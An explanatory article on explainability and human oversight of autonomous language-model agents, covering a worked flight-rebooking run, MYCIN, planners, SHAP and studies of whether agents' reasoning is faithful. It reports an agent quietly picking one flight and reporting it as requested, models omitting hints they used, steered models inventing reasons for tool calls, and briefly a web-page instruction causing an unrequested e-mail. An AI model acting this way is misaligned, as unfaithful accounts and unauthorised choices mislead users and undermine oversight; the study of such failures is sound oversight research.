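# Explainability and human oversight of autonomous language-model agents

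## What a language-model agent is and what it means to explain and oversee one

A language-model agent is a computer system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until it judges the task done. An agent can send an email, run a command or buy a ticket itself, often while the person who set the task is doing something else, whereas a chatbot's answer has no effect until a person acts on it. Explainability research studies how people can find out why a system did what it did. Human oversight is a person's ability to monitor, understand, intervene in and stop a system. Oversight depends on explanation because people can't usefully intervene if they don't understand what the system is doing.

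Consumer agents spread quickly in the autumn of 2026. Meta's Muse, which sends email, books travel and shops for its user, launched in September. Within about six weeks, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up, and a quarter of them use it daily, according to company figures (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). On 2 December, OpenAI opened a rival, Dots, to its $20-a-month subscribers. Dots browses, emails and buys through whatever accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Still, a survey of 7,675 people found that only 8% of US adults used such systems (Rijo, 2026, *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*).

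### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) is an engineer's account of how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works. Software around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and some facts about the computer it is running on. The model reads the prompt and then either writes a message to the user or emits a tool call, which is a structured request to use a tool. After a tool call, the surrounding software carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This can repeat for hundreds of calls before the model writes its closing message. Planning happens in the same loop, through a tool that only updates a written task plan, so the model can revise the plan as results come in.

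The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the software supplies its apparent memory by feeding earlier text back into the prompt. A prompt has a maximum length, and when a long run nears that limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, part of which is encrypted. Late in a run, the model may therefore be acting on a condensed version of early events, which makes it harder to reconstruct afterward what information the agent had.

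In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) call the software surrounding a model the harness, and they argue that a model without one is not an agent. They divide the harness into eight components, including memory, tools, rules on which actions need a person's approval, and record-keeping. The same model can perform much better or worse depending on its harness. In one comparison they cite, Claude Opus 4.5 solved one of 50 mobile-software tasks (2%) in one harness and six (12%) in another. Those counts are too small to give the ratio much weight, but the paper also cites a test in which GPT-4o went from solving 6.7% of the hard tasks in a general-purpose harness to 21.5% in one built for the job. An explanation that covers only the model can therefore miss the cause of an agent's odd behavior, which is sometimes that it lacked the right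 tool.

### A run in which an agent rebooks a flight

A run has a standard notation, which Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, set out as follows:

aₜ ∼ π(· | sₜ),  sₜ₊₁ ← Update(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

Here sₜ is the agent's state at step t, meaning all the information available to it, aₜ is the action it takes, and oₜ is what it observes as a result. The symbol π stands for the rule that picks actions, which in practice is the model working under its instructions. The ∼ means that the action is drawn from a probability distribution, so the same state can lead to different actions. Update combines the latest action and observation with the current state to produce the next one. The whole sequence of steps is called the trajectory.

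Suppose a customer wants to move a flight to a later departure on the same date and keep a checked bag. That request and the four tools below come from a case study in *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026); the flights, prices and replies are fictional.

- s₀: the request, the airline's policy and the tool descriptions
- a₀: call `get_booking`
- o₀: a 13:10 departure with one checked bag; the fare allows changes
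- s₁: all of the above, plus a plan to find later flights, price the change, get approval and make the change
- a₁: call `search_options` for the same route and date
- o₁: three later flights, at 15:40, 18:05 and 20:15
- s₂: all of the above, with three candidates and no stated preference among them
- a₂: call `quote_change` for the 15:40 only (**the hidden choice**)
- o₂: the change is allowed, the bag carries over, the fee is $60
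- s₃: all of the above, with the plan revised to seek approval for the 15:40
- a₃: a message asking the customer to approve the 15:40 for $60, bag included
- o₃: the customer agrees
- s₄: all of the above, with permission to proceed
- a₄: call `commit_change`
- o₄: the new booking
- s₅: the agent judges the task done and reports that it has moved the flight as requested

All three flights were "later", but the customer never said how much later they wanted to fly or whether they would wait longer to save money. If the 20:15 carried no fee, the customer would not find out, because the agent never priced it and at o₃ the customer only approved one flight rather than choosing among three.

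The agent met a common standard for customer-service agents. It listed the details of the change and got an explicit yes before changing the booking, as required by the airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test of such agents. The case study's own instructions also required it to resolve missing preferences with the customer. The agent broke that instruction at a₂, and a customer could not tell this from the closing message.

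Experiments suggest that real models fill such gaps with their own preferences. *PriceBench* (2026) tested 28 models from eight providers on pairs of acceptable booking options, showed each pair in both orders, and estimated from the choices how each model weighed attributes such as price and quality. More capable models chose more consistently, but capability did not predict what they preferred. Some weaker models kept picking the option in the same list position. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) put models in the role of a travel agent and converted their choices into willingness to pay, the extra money a model would spend to get a feature. The amounts differed between models and shifted when the prompt contained the user's past choices or a description of the user. A little context can therefore steer an agent, but when the customer supplies none, the choice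 depends on the model's own preferences.

Both studies used simulated choices rather than following real customers, but a third result supports the same conclusion. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models systematically fail to distinguish cases where a user's stated preferences determine the choice from cases where they don't. The paper warns that agents built on such models may take actions the user never authorised and present them as what the user wanted. This warning is an inference from a controlled evaluation, but it closely matches a₂ and the closing message.

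### Interpretability, explainability, auditability and transparency

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that people often use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. Distinguishing them is useful for the flight run because they address different questions.

Interpretability is insight into a model's internal computation. Here, it would explain what inside the model led it to choose the 15:40 in a₂. The model may have learned to favour short waits, or it may have chosen the 15:40 only because it was first in the list. A researcher might find out by altering the model's internal representations and checking whether the choice changes. No record of tool calls contains this information, and the customer could do very little with it.

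The customer wants to know why the agent offered this flight and not the evening one, and what to say differently next time. Explainability is the capacity to give a particular person a useful account of why the system acted as it did. Here, a useful account would be "The agent took 'later' to mean the next departure and priced nothing else." An account is faithful if it reports what actually produced the behaviour, which readers cannot judge from how well it is phrased.

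Auditability means that someone other than the agent can check what happened. For example, an auditor can use a complete, unaltered record, with times and call arguments, to check whether the customer agreed to the $60 before the agent called `commit_change`. A theory of the model's internals or a helpful paragraph written for the customer wouldn't establish this. But even a perfect record might not show why the agent passed over two flights.

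Raza and colleagues use transparency as the umbrella term for all of these. The term also covers facts that hold before any run starts, such as who operates the agent, under what instructions and on what commercial terms, including whether anyone earns money if the customer ends up on the 15:40. Osmonbekov reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Such a fee need not bias an agent's choices, but a customer would want to know about it, and the operator has to disclose it because inspecting a single run will not reveal the contract.

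### Who asks, and what they ask

Explaining agents is hard in large part because many people can have a claim to an explanation. If the flight booking also covered a travelling companion, that person would have a claim too, despite never having used the agent.

| Who asks | A question about the flight run | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| User | Why am I on the 15:40, and can I still change it? | A short account in plain words and a way to undo the change |
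| Developer | Why did the agent price one flight when its instructions told it to resolve missing preferences? | The full execution trace, and repeat runs with altered inputs |
| Affected third party (the companion) | Why did someone else's agent move my seat, and where do I complain? | Notice of what the agent did and a route to a remedy |
| Auditor | Does this agent get a yes before every change, over thousands of bookings? | Signed, time-stamped records that the auditor can replay |
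| Court | Did the customer authorise the charge, and if not, who must bear it? | Evidence of what each party did, knew and had a duty to do |

Raza and colleagues list users, developers, auditors, regulators and affected third parties, and propose deriving a separate view for each from one shared record. That seems right but incomplete. A trace that satisfies a developer may be useless to a customer who wants $60 back. A court has different needs from both because it has to apportion accountability, meaning an obligation to justify conduct to someone who can impose consequences. It must do so between parties who each have a reason to dispute the evidence.

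Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which lay people's trust depended on how accurately an explanation represented the model, while experts' trust depended on how well it matched what they already believed. If that holds for agents, an experienced auditor could accept an explanation too readily because it fits their existing beliefs.

### Approving, supervising and reviewing

A person can approve each step before the agent takes it. In the flight run, the customer would have to approve four tool calls, three of them look-ups that change nothing. The hidden choice is in one of those look-ups, and a customer clicking through requests would probably approve it without noticing the choice. Designers tend to require approval only for steps with consequences. Gertler and colleagues give the example of a research agent that searches and reads freely but needs the user's permission to sign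 in somewhere, upload a file or submit a form. OpenAI's consumer products take a similar approach. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes a ChatGPT feature that completes purchases with the user's approval. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent spots a price drop on a television and checks the shop's policy unprompted, then starts a refund request once the user approves.

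Under supervision, the agent goes ahead without asking while a person watches and can intervene. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (Jang and Sundar, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT's agent mode, which displays its steps live and has buttons to pause the agent and to take over the browser. The paper argues that this mode shows more steps than users can review and gives them no way to redirect the agent mid-run except by doing the work themselves. It is a position paper, not a user study, so it doesn't measure how often people miss things. The flight run suggests that they easily could, because a supervising customer would have only the few seconds before the agent moved on to notice that two of the three flights were no longer being considered.

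Reviewing a run afterwards takes nobody's attention while the agent works, so it suits an agent that runs overnight. It requires a good record, and it happens too late to prevent any of the agent's actions. This matters more when an action is hard to undo. The customer could perhaps reverse the rebooking for another fee, but nobody can unsend an email. A single run can combine all of these arrangements, with a person watching while the agent looks things up freely, approving any payment before the agent makes it, and reviewing the log afterwards.

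Agent autonomy is how much an agent does without a person's involvement. Jang and Sundar describe the usual view that a system is more "agentic" the less its user has to instruct it and step in. User autonomy is a person's capacity to direct their affairs by their own values and decisions. Reducing agent autonomy sometimes increases user autonomy, but not always. At s₂, asking how late the customer was willing to fly would have made the agent slightly less independent and given the customer a real decision. An agent that also stopped to ask about the seat row, the meal and the format of the receipt would be less autonomous without giving the customer more control over things that matter to them. And a customer who has told the agent always to take the cheapest flight home can leave it to run unattended and still have their own decision carried out.

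## How explaining an agent differs from explaining a rule or a prediction

Some programs in the 1970s could truthfully answer the kind of question the flight customer asked, why this option and not another, because people had written down in advance everything the program would take into account. Nobody writes this down for a language model. Researchers have since found ways to explain systems that learn from examples, but those methods suit systems that make one prediction and stop.

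### MYCIN and the rules it applied

MYCIN was a Stanford University program that advised doctors on infections and the drugs to treat them. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules supplied by specialists. For example, one rule said that a round, gram-negative organism probably belongs to the genus *Neisseria*, with a certainty factor of 0.8. The certainty factor measured how strongly the premises supported the conclusion. MYCIN worked backwards from goals. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules with conclusions about identity, turned each unknown premise into a new goal, and prompted the doctor for facts it couldn't derive.

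A doctor using MYCIN could reply to any of its questions by typing WHY. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital. When the doctor typed WHY, MYCIN replied that the answer would help to determine the organism's category. It listed three facts already established about the organism and printed rule 037, under which a "no" would point to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY printed the rule that needed the category. HOW worked in the other direction, showing how MYCIN had established a fact. When the doctor asked about the result of the gram stain, MYCIN printed "You said so" and the number of the question.

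These replies came from the history tree, a record MYCIN built during the consultation. For each goal, the tree recorded which rules MYCIN had tried, whether each had succeeded and, if not, which clause had failed. This let MYCIN explain why it had not reached a particular conclusion. In one example, a doctor asked why it had ruled out streptococcus. MYCIN found the only rule that could have identified streptococcus and reported that the rule required a round organism, which this one wasn't.

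MYCIN's explanation was faithful by construction, because the text on the screen was a translation of the rule that the program had just used. Deleting rule 037 would have removed both the question about the hospital and the explanation for it. However, the routines that answered each type of question relied on a programmer's understanding of how MYCIN selected its rules, so the explanations could have become wrong if someone changed the selection without updating the routines. Anyone could check for that by reading the code.

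Explanation began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the team started with a command that displayed the current rule in a programming language, then realised that an English version would be useful to physicians. In a later survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for such a program.

MYCIN could not explain the reasons behind its rules, however. Clancey discovered this when he tried to use the rules to teach medical students, as he describes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. One rule was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but MYCIN did not contain this information. Without it, a student cannot judge when a severe infection justifies an exception, as a doctor who knows the reason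 can. Wallis and Shortliffe's *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* gives another example, a rule that recommended two drugs together but omitted the fact that each strengthens the other.

MYCIN also couldn't explain the order of its questions, which was sometimes arbitrary. It tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, the order in which people had entered them. It might therefore ask about alcoholism before steroids only because rule 535 comes before rule 543, and a student would find no diagnostic strategy in that order. The order of clauses within a rule often did reflect an expert's strategy, but the expert had not written that strategy down. Clancey also found that physicians often couldn't say why the rules they followed were correct.

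A current language model can fluently explain the tetracycline rule, including the drug's effect on teeth. But there is no guarantee that this reasoning played any part in the model's own prescription, and researchers have to test whether such explanations are faithful. MYCIN's explanations were shallower, but the doctor could rely on them to show how the program had reached its advice.

### Planners and the purpose of each step

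A classical planner starts from a description of the current situation, a goal and a list of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold after it. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. It has to keep track of which later precondition each step satisfies, so the purpose of each step is on record.

Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, turned such records into proofs. In their example a planner works out how to send a photo from a phone, and the user wants to know why the plan includes opening the album. Opening it puts the phone in album mode, which selecting a picture requires. The user must select a picture before pressing "send by e-mail", and pressing that button is part of sending the picture, which was the task. The main axiom behind this chain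 is:

CR(s, p, s′) ∧ Nec(s′) ⇒ Nec(s)

Here CR(s, p, s′) means that step s brings about the condition p that step s′ requires, and Nec means that a step is necessary to the plan. So a step is necessary if it makes another necessary step possible, and the chain ends at the goal or at a task the user specified. If the planner is sound, every explanation derived this way is valid. The prototype found its proofs within a few seconds. Ulm University's *PANDA Explanation* translates them into English or German.

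"Necessary" here means only that the step serves a purpose in this plan, and another plan might do without it. A valid proof can also mislead. Lindner and Olz, in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, point out that causal links do not distinguish an action that enables another from one that requires another, which can make explanations counter-intuitive. And a proof from the planner's own model of the world may be useless to someone with a different model. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call such an account a soliloquy. In their approach, the system suggests changes to the person's model until the plan looks optimal under it. For instance, if a delivery robot takes the long corridor, it may be enough to tell a bystander that the short one is closed.

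People who ask why an agent took an action usually have an alternative in mind. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) observe in *Explainable Planning* that "because it got me closer to the goal" doesn't answer their question. They propose running the plan up to the disputed point, inserting the action the person would have taken, planning again from there and comparing the results. In one of their cases, a planner for an electricity network reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. It does so because the network will be too heavily loaded to rearrange by the evening peak, but the action looks pointless to someone who doesn't know that.

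The literature calls the rejected alternative a foil. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), an explanation has to let the questioner verify either that the planner could not have arrived at the foil or that the foil is no better by some criterion such as cost. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) extends an interactive tool for contrastive questions to a wider class of planning problems. All of this work relies on a defined set of actions and an explicit way of comparing plans. Most planners are also deterministic, as Fox and colleagues note, so they produce the same plan each time they are given the same problem. If a planner instructed to minimise the fee had handled the flight change, it would have had to compare the fees for all three flights, and the customer could have checked the comparison.

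### LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations

A system that has learned from examples usually contains no rules or preconditions to print. It may be a neural network with millions of numbers. Methods that explain such a system from outside treat it as a function, y = f(x), and find out how the output y changes when the input x changes.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, one of the best-known explanation methods. To explain the classification of a document, LIME makes many copies with different words missing and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results and uses the words with the largest coefficients as the explanation. The linear model only needs to approximate the classifier on documents similar to this one. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates that the fitting adds uncertainty of its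 own. For example, LIME draws the altered copies at random, so another draw can produce a somewhat different explanation.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the input features. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes the payout as the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction.

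A hypothetical classifier estimates how likely a job posting is to be in IT by checking only for the words "software" and "developer". Its estimate is 90% when both words appear, 50% for "software" alone, and 10% for "developer" alone (it could be a property developer) or for neither. If each word appears in half of all postings, independently of the other, the average estimate is 40%. A posting with both words is 50 points above that average, and those points are to be divided between the two words.

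Let v(S) be the average estimate when the words in the set S are present and the rest vary:

- v(neither fixed) = 40
- v(software) = (90 + 50)/2 = 70
- v(developer) = (90 + 10)/2 = 50
- v(both) = 90

How much a word adds depends on which word comes first. "Software" adds 30 points if it comes first (from 40 to 70) and 40 points if it comes after "developer" (from 50 to 90). The Shapley value, φ, is the average over the possible orders:

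φ(software) = ½(70 − 40) + ½(90 − 50) = 35

φ(developer) = ½(50 − 40) + ½(90 − 70) = 15

The two values add up to the 50 points. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up feature by feature, only one satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. The division is therefore principled, but it does not describe how the classifier works. "Developer" has no effect by itself and matters only next to "software", which a reader could not tell from the figure of 15.

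Exact calculation also quickly becomes impractical, because two features give four combinations and 30 give more than a billion. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the usual approximation assumes the features are independent and the model is linear. Words in real job postings are not independent. "Software" and "developer" tend to appear together, so a method that varies them separately tests the classifier on postings that hardly anyone writes.

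A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change to the input that would change the result. If the invented classifier labels a posting as IT at 50% or above, deleting "software" lowers the estimate from 90% to 10% and changes the label. Deleting only "developer" lowers the estimate to 50%, so the label stays. The counterfactual explanation would therefore mention only "software", even though SHAP gives "developer" 15 points. This is often the most useful explanation for someone whom a system has turned down for a loan, because it shows them what to change.

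### What changes when the system is an agent

With all of these methods, a person can change one part of the input, keep the rest fixed and run the function again with almost no effort. That is much harder with an agent. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, argue that an explanation of an agent must cover its whole trajectory rather than a single mapping y = f(x), because a run succeeds or fails as a whole. In the flight run, a developer could apply SHAP to the last tool call, a₄, to find which text in the prompt made the model change the booking. The answer would presumably be the customer's "yes". That would be correct but unhelpful, because the agent had settled on the 15:40 two steps earlier, when it priced only that flight.

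Some of the causes also lie outside the model. For example, the airline's search tool might sort flights by departure time, and the model might favour whatever comes first in a list. A programmer at the airline would then have contributed to the choice, and studying the model alone would not reveal this. In *From Models to Systems*, a survey of explanation methods for agents and other models that use tools, Roth, Edwards and colleagues (2026) argue for this reason that explanations should cover the whole system, including which tools an agent used, how it used them, and how the results caused what it did next.

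A small misjudgement early in a run can also cascade through the tasks that depend on it. Zhu and colleagues call this "planning fragility" and list it among the main risks of such systems. If an agent misreads a date at its second step, each later step may be sensible given the wrong date, so a reviewer who examines the steps one at a time could approve nearly all of them. Even rare errors accumulate over a run. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, and the agent never repairs a mistake, the whole run has about a 67% chance of being right (0.98²⁰). Real agents do repair some mistakes, which makes the explanation harder because an error in the record may not be the one that affected the outcome.

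Nobody listed the agent's options, either. MYCIN could explain why it hadn't concluded streptococcus because its rules defined every route to that conclusion, and a planner's foils come from a fixed set of actions. An agent has a fixed set of tools, but it can call them with almost any arguments and can write any message. At s₂ the agent could have checked the price of all three flights or asked how late the customer was willing to travel. The execution trace shows that it did neither, but not whether the model ever represented those possibilities. A written plan doesn't settle this, because nothing forces a language model to follow the plan it wrote, whereas a classical planner's steps have to satisfy one another's preconditions.

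Finally, an agent can respond differently to the same request each time it runs. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), a review of trust, risk and security in multi-agent systems, warns that this randomness makes decisions harder to trace, verify and audit for compliance. It also makes a single run harder to explain. Suppose a developer repeats the flight run 20 times and the agent picks the 15:40 in 14 of them. The developer then repeats the test with the search results in reverse order, and the number drops to 6. That would be good evidence that list position influences the agent, but it would not prove that list position decided the run the customer is complaining about, since the agent still picked the 15:40 fairly often with the list reversed. The developer would also need a copy of the booking system for these tests, because repeating the real run would keep changing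 the customer's flight.

### An experiment on both kinds of explanation

Chaduvula and colleagues tried to measure how explaining predictions differs from explaining agents. For predictions, they trained two classifiers to pick out IT jobs from online postings. One was logistic regression, a simple linear method, applied to word counts that give more weight to distinctive words. The other was a small neural network. They altered the inputs slightly and used Spearman's ρ to check whether the explanations still ranked the features in the same order. A ρ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Logistic regression scored 0.86 and the neural network 0.61. The explanations looked sensible, with "software" pushing towards IT and "accounting" pushing away from it.

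The paper's abstract cites the logistic regression's 0.86 as evidence that attribution is stable for predictions. That model needs SHAP least, because anyone can read its coefficients directly. The neural network is closer to a language model, and its explanations were much less stable. Stable explanations can also be unfaithful, since a method that highlighted the same wrong words every time would score a perfect 1.

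For agents, the team used two benchmarks. TAU-bench Airline, a predecessor of the τ²-Bench test of customer-service agents, has 50 tasks such as rebooking and cancelling flights, and the agent ran on OpenAI's o4-mini. AssistantBench has 33 tasks that involve finding information on the web, and the team used a browsing agent running on GPT-4.1. Both models date from 2025 and are well behind current ones, so the failure rates are weak evidence about today's agents.

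GPT-5 then checked the trace of each run for violations of six rubrics, without being told whether the run had succeeded. For example, "state tracking consistency" requires an agent to keep a coherent picture of the situation from step to step, and "tool correctness" requires valid tool calls with valid parameters. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages for TAU-bench Airline. The last column comes from a further test with SHAP.

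| Rubric | Violations in 19 failed runs | Violations in 31 successful runs | Mean absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | 12 (63.2%) | 13 (41.9%) | 0.473 |
| State tracking consistency | 10 (52.6%) | 6 (19.4%) | 0.422 |
| Tool correctness | 6 (31.6%) | 14 (45.2%) | 0.415 |
| Tool choice accuracy | 5 (26.3%) | 9 (29.0%) | 0.122 |
| Error awareness and recovery | 13 (68.4%) | 21 (67.7%) | 0.115 |
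| Plan adherence | 4 (21.1%) | 4 (12.9%) | 0.090 |

State tracking stands out, as the judge found violations in 52.6% of failures and 19.4% of successes, a ratio of 2.7. Chaduvula and colleagues interpret this as slow failure, in which the agent's representation of the booking grows less accurate until a final call goes wrong. They also report that a violation reduces the probability of success by 49%, a relative figure. Runs with a violation succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without one, a difference of 36 percentage points.

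The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Sixteen runs had a state-tracking violation, and 10 of them failed. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the difference between failed and successful runs, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. With six rubrics, one is fairly likely to look predictive by chance, and the usual correction for six comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.008.

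The paper's tables are also inconsistent. The rubric percentages fit 31 successes and 19 failures, but the results table gives 28 and 22. If the results table is right and the rubric analysis counted three failures as successes, the share of runs with a state-tracking violation could range from 45% of failures (10 of 22) against 21% of successes to 59% of failures (13 of 22) against 11% of successes. At the lower end, the difference would miss even the ordinary 5% significance threshold. State tracking may well be a weakness of these agents, and a developer would be right to look into it, but 50 runs don't establish that it is one.

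Tool correctness showed the opposite pattern, with violations more common in successful runs (14 of 31, or 45.2%) than in failed ones (6 of 19, or 31.6%). Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that the rubric catches minor, recoverable mistakes and that agents that make them may be attempting more complex calls. They may be right, but with so few runs, the difference could also easily be due to chance.

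The AssistantBench results are even weaker evidence, because the agent succeeded in only two of 33 attempts (6%, though the paper prints 17.39%). The judge found poor tool choices in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success, and the paper describes poor tool choice as a decisive type of failure. But even if tool choice had nothing to do with the outcome, there would be a 29% chance that neither success contained a tool-choice violation. The judge also marked both successful runs as violating intent alignment, meaning that the agent's actions did not fit the task it had just completed. Either the rubric or the judge is wrong here, and the paper reports no comparison of the judge's labels with human ones.

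The team then connected the two kinds of explanation in a "bridging experiment". They reduced each TAU-bench run to six yes-or-no values, one per rubric, trained a logistic regression to predict success from those values, and used SHAP to explain its predictions. Intent alignment, state tracking and tool correctness had the most influence on the predictions. They conclude that attribution is useful for summarising many runs but can't show where or how a particular run went wrong.

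That conclusion is probably right, but the experiment could hardly have come out differently. The team had discarded the order of events, the tool calls and the text before applying SHAP, so no method could have recovered the step at which a run failed. They did not apply SHAP or LIME to the agent's own choice of action, which would have been the real test. They also had no independent record of where each run failed, so the paper has no accuracy score to support its claim that the rubrics consistently localise breakdowns. The SHAP ranking can mislead too. Tool correctness is almost level with state tracking only because the averages ignore direction, and violations of tool correctness were associated with success.

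### Explaining the whole system, and what attribution can still do

The best argument for explaining whole systems is about responsibility and doesn't depend on those numbers. As Raza and colleagues put it, responsibility for an agent's actions rests on its trajectory, so explaining one output leaves out most of what anyone would be held responsible for.

Chaduvula and colleagues propose a format for such an explanation, the Minimal Explanation Packet, which combines a readable explanation with the evidence for it and some indication of how reliable it is. For the flight run, the explanation might be that the agent took "later" to mean the next departure. The evidence would be the search result listing three flights and the single call for a price. To show reliability, the packet could include the results of repeating the run from s₂, along with a rubric violation for failing to ask about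 a missing preference. MYCIN's explanations didn't need an indication of reliability, since they came straight from the rules it had applied. The team used the packet to organise their own analysis and didn't test whether it helps a developer find a fault or a customer understand one.

A trace also contains less than MYCIN's history tree did. The tree recorded the failed clause that ruled out streptococcus, but the trace records only the call for one price, not why the agent passed over the other flights. To learn that, somebody has to investigate the model's choice at a₂, and methods for explaining single predictions are useful here. If a developer saves the state s₂, the agent's step is again a function with a fixed input, and the developer can ask what made this call more probable than another. Chaduvula and colleagues accept that SHAP and LIME can be informative at single steps if the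 analyst also knows which actions the agent considered and what information it was acting on, and has some way to combine the steps into an account of the run.

Suppose an agent reads a web page and then unexpectedly sends an e-mail, and the developer wants to know whether an instruction hidden in the page was responsible. The prompt may contain thousands of words, far too many for exact Shapley values, but the developer could treat the user's request, the standing instructions, the web page and the earlier tool results as four features. That gives only 16 combinations, so the developer can test them all, running each several times to allow for randomness. If the agent almost never sends the e-mail without the page, the page is the likely cause, and the developer can then search it passage by passage.

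Attribution is also useful across many runs. An operator with 10,000 runs and a list of violations for each could use SHAP, as the bridging experiment did, to see which kinds of violation are most strongly associated with failure. With that many runs, the operator would be far less likely to be misled by chance than in that experiment. The result would still be a correlation, so the operator would have to fix the suspected fault and measure whether more runs succeed.

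Nobody has worked out how to combine the steps. For the flight run, this would mean connecting the influence of list order at a₂ with the approval at a₃, where the customer agreed to the only flight offered.

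## Whether an agent's own account of its reasons can be trusted

A developer who wants to know why the agent priced only the 15:40 flight could ask the agent instead of using attribution methods. It would reply immediately in clear English, and the reply might be right. How much the developer should trust the reply depends partly on what kind of account it is. An agent produces several accounts during a run, at different moments and from different information.

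### Four accounts of one run

| Account | In the flight run | It is faithful if | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, written early on | "Find later flights, price the change, get approval" | The agent's later actions depend on it | Compare it with the execution trace, or alter a step and see whether the actions change |
| Reasoning text, written just before an action | "The 15:40 is the next departure, so I'll price that one" | It includes what led the model to choose the action | Edit it, swap it for other reasoning, or compare it with signals inside the model |
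| Answer when someone asks why | "You seemed to want to leave as early as possible" | It gives the causes that were at work at the time | Remove the supposed cause and repeat the step |
| Final report | "I've moved your flight as requested" | It matches what the agent did and omits nothing important | Compare it with the execution trace |

An agent's plan can match the trace of its actions without having guided them, because the agent might have taken the same steps anyway. Altering the plan and seeing whether the actions change is therefore a better test than comparing the plan with the trace. The final report is the easiest of the agent's accounts to check, since its claims are about events and can be checked against a good log.

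An agent's answer to "why?" deserves the least trust. The model has to work out its earlier reasons from the text in its prompt, often with little more to go on than an outsider reading the same record, and sometimes with less. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) notes that the standard chat format for Qwen3, a family of models that anyone can download and run, deletes earlier reasoning text from the prompt, so an agent built this way explains its actions without seeing the reasoning it wrote beforehand. People have a similar weakness. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1977 psychology paper by Nisbett and Wilson, who argued that a person's coherent explanation of their own behaviour may have little to do with its causes.

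### Whether reasoning text affects actions

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that irrelevant features of a prompt could sway a model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning text. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues tested this text by cutting it short, paraphrasing it and inserting mistakes. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) summarises both studies. By 2025, Chen and colleagues had found that models mentioned a hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where they had used it (Cartagena and Teixeira, *Mind the GAP*, 2026). Researchers have since applied similar tests to agents' actions, and at first sight their results disagree.

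Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for a decision inside the model before it had written any reasoning. They gave two small models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests with descriptions of tools, some of them useless for the request, and recorded whether the model called a tool. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output) as input, to predict the tool call from the activations just before the first word of reasoning. They scored the probe by the chance that it would rank a random case with a tool call above a random case without one, so guessing would score 50%. It scored over 90% for both models on both benchmarks, and over 95% in three of the four combinations.

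A high score doesn't prove that the model had already decided. If a user asks for a song and no tool can play music, the probe may only be detecting that mismatch, and a person reading the prompt could make the same prediction. The team therefore tried to change the decision directly, by steering:

v = μ₊ − μ₋,  h′ = h + αv

Here μ₊ is the average activation in cases where the model called a tool, μ₋ is the average where it didn't, and v is the difference. Adding a multiple α of v to the activations h pushes the model towards a tool call, and subtracting it pushes the model away from one. At the strongest settings, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the push. Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions.

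The reasoning text usually supported the decision the model was steered towards. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it reasoned that the user might have the volume tool in mind, and set the volume to 100. Steering this model towards tool calls changed 62 of 100 decisions on the same benchmark. Two other language models, acting as judges, agreed on how to classify the reasoning in 58 of those cases. In 53 of those 58, they found that the model had invented facts or intentions to support a call that the steering had caused.

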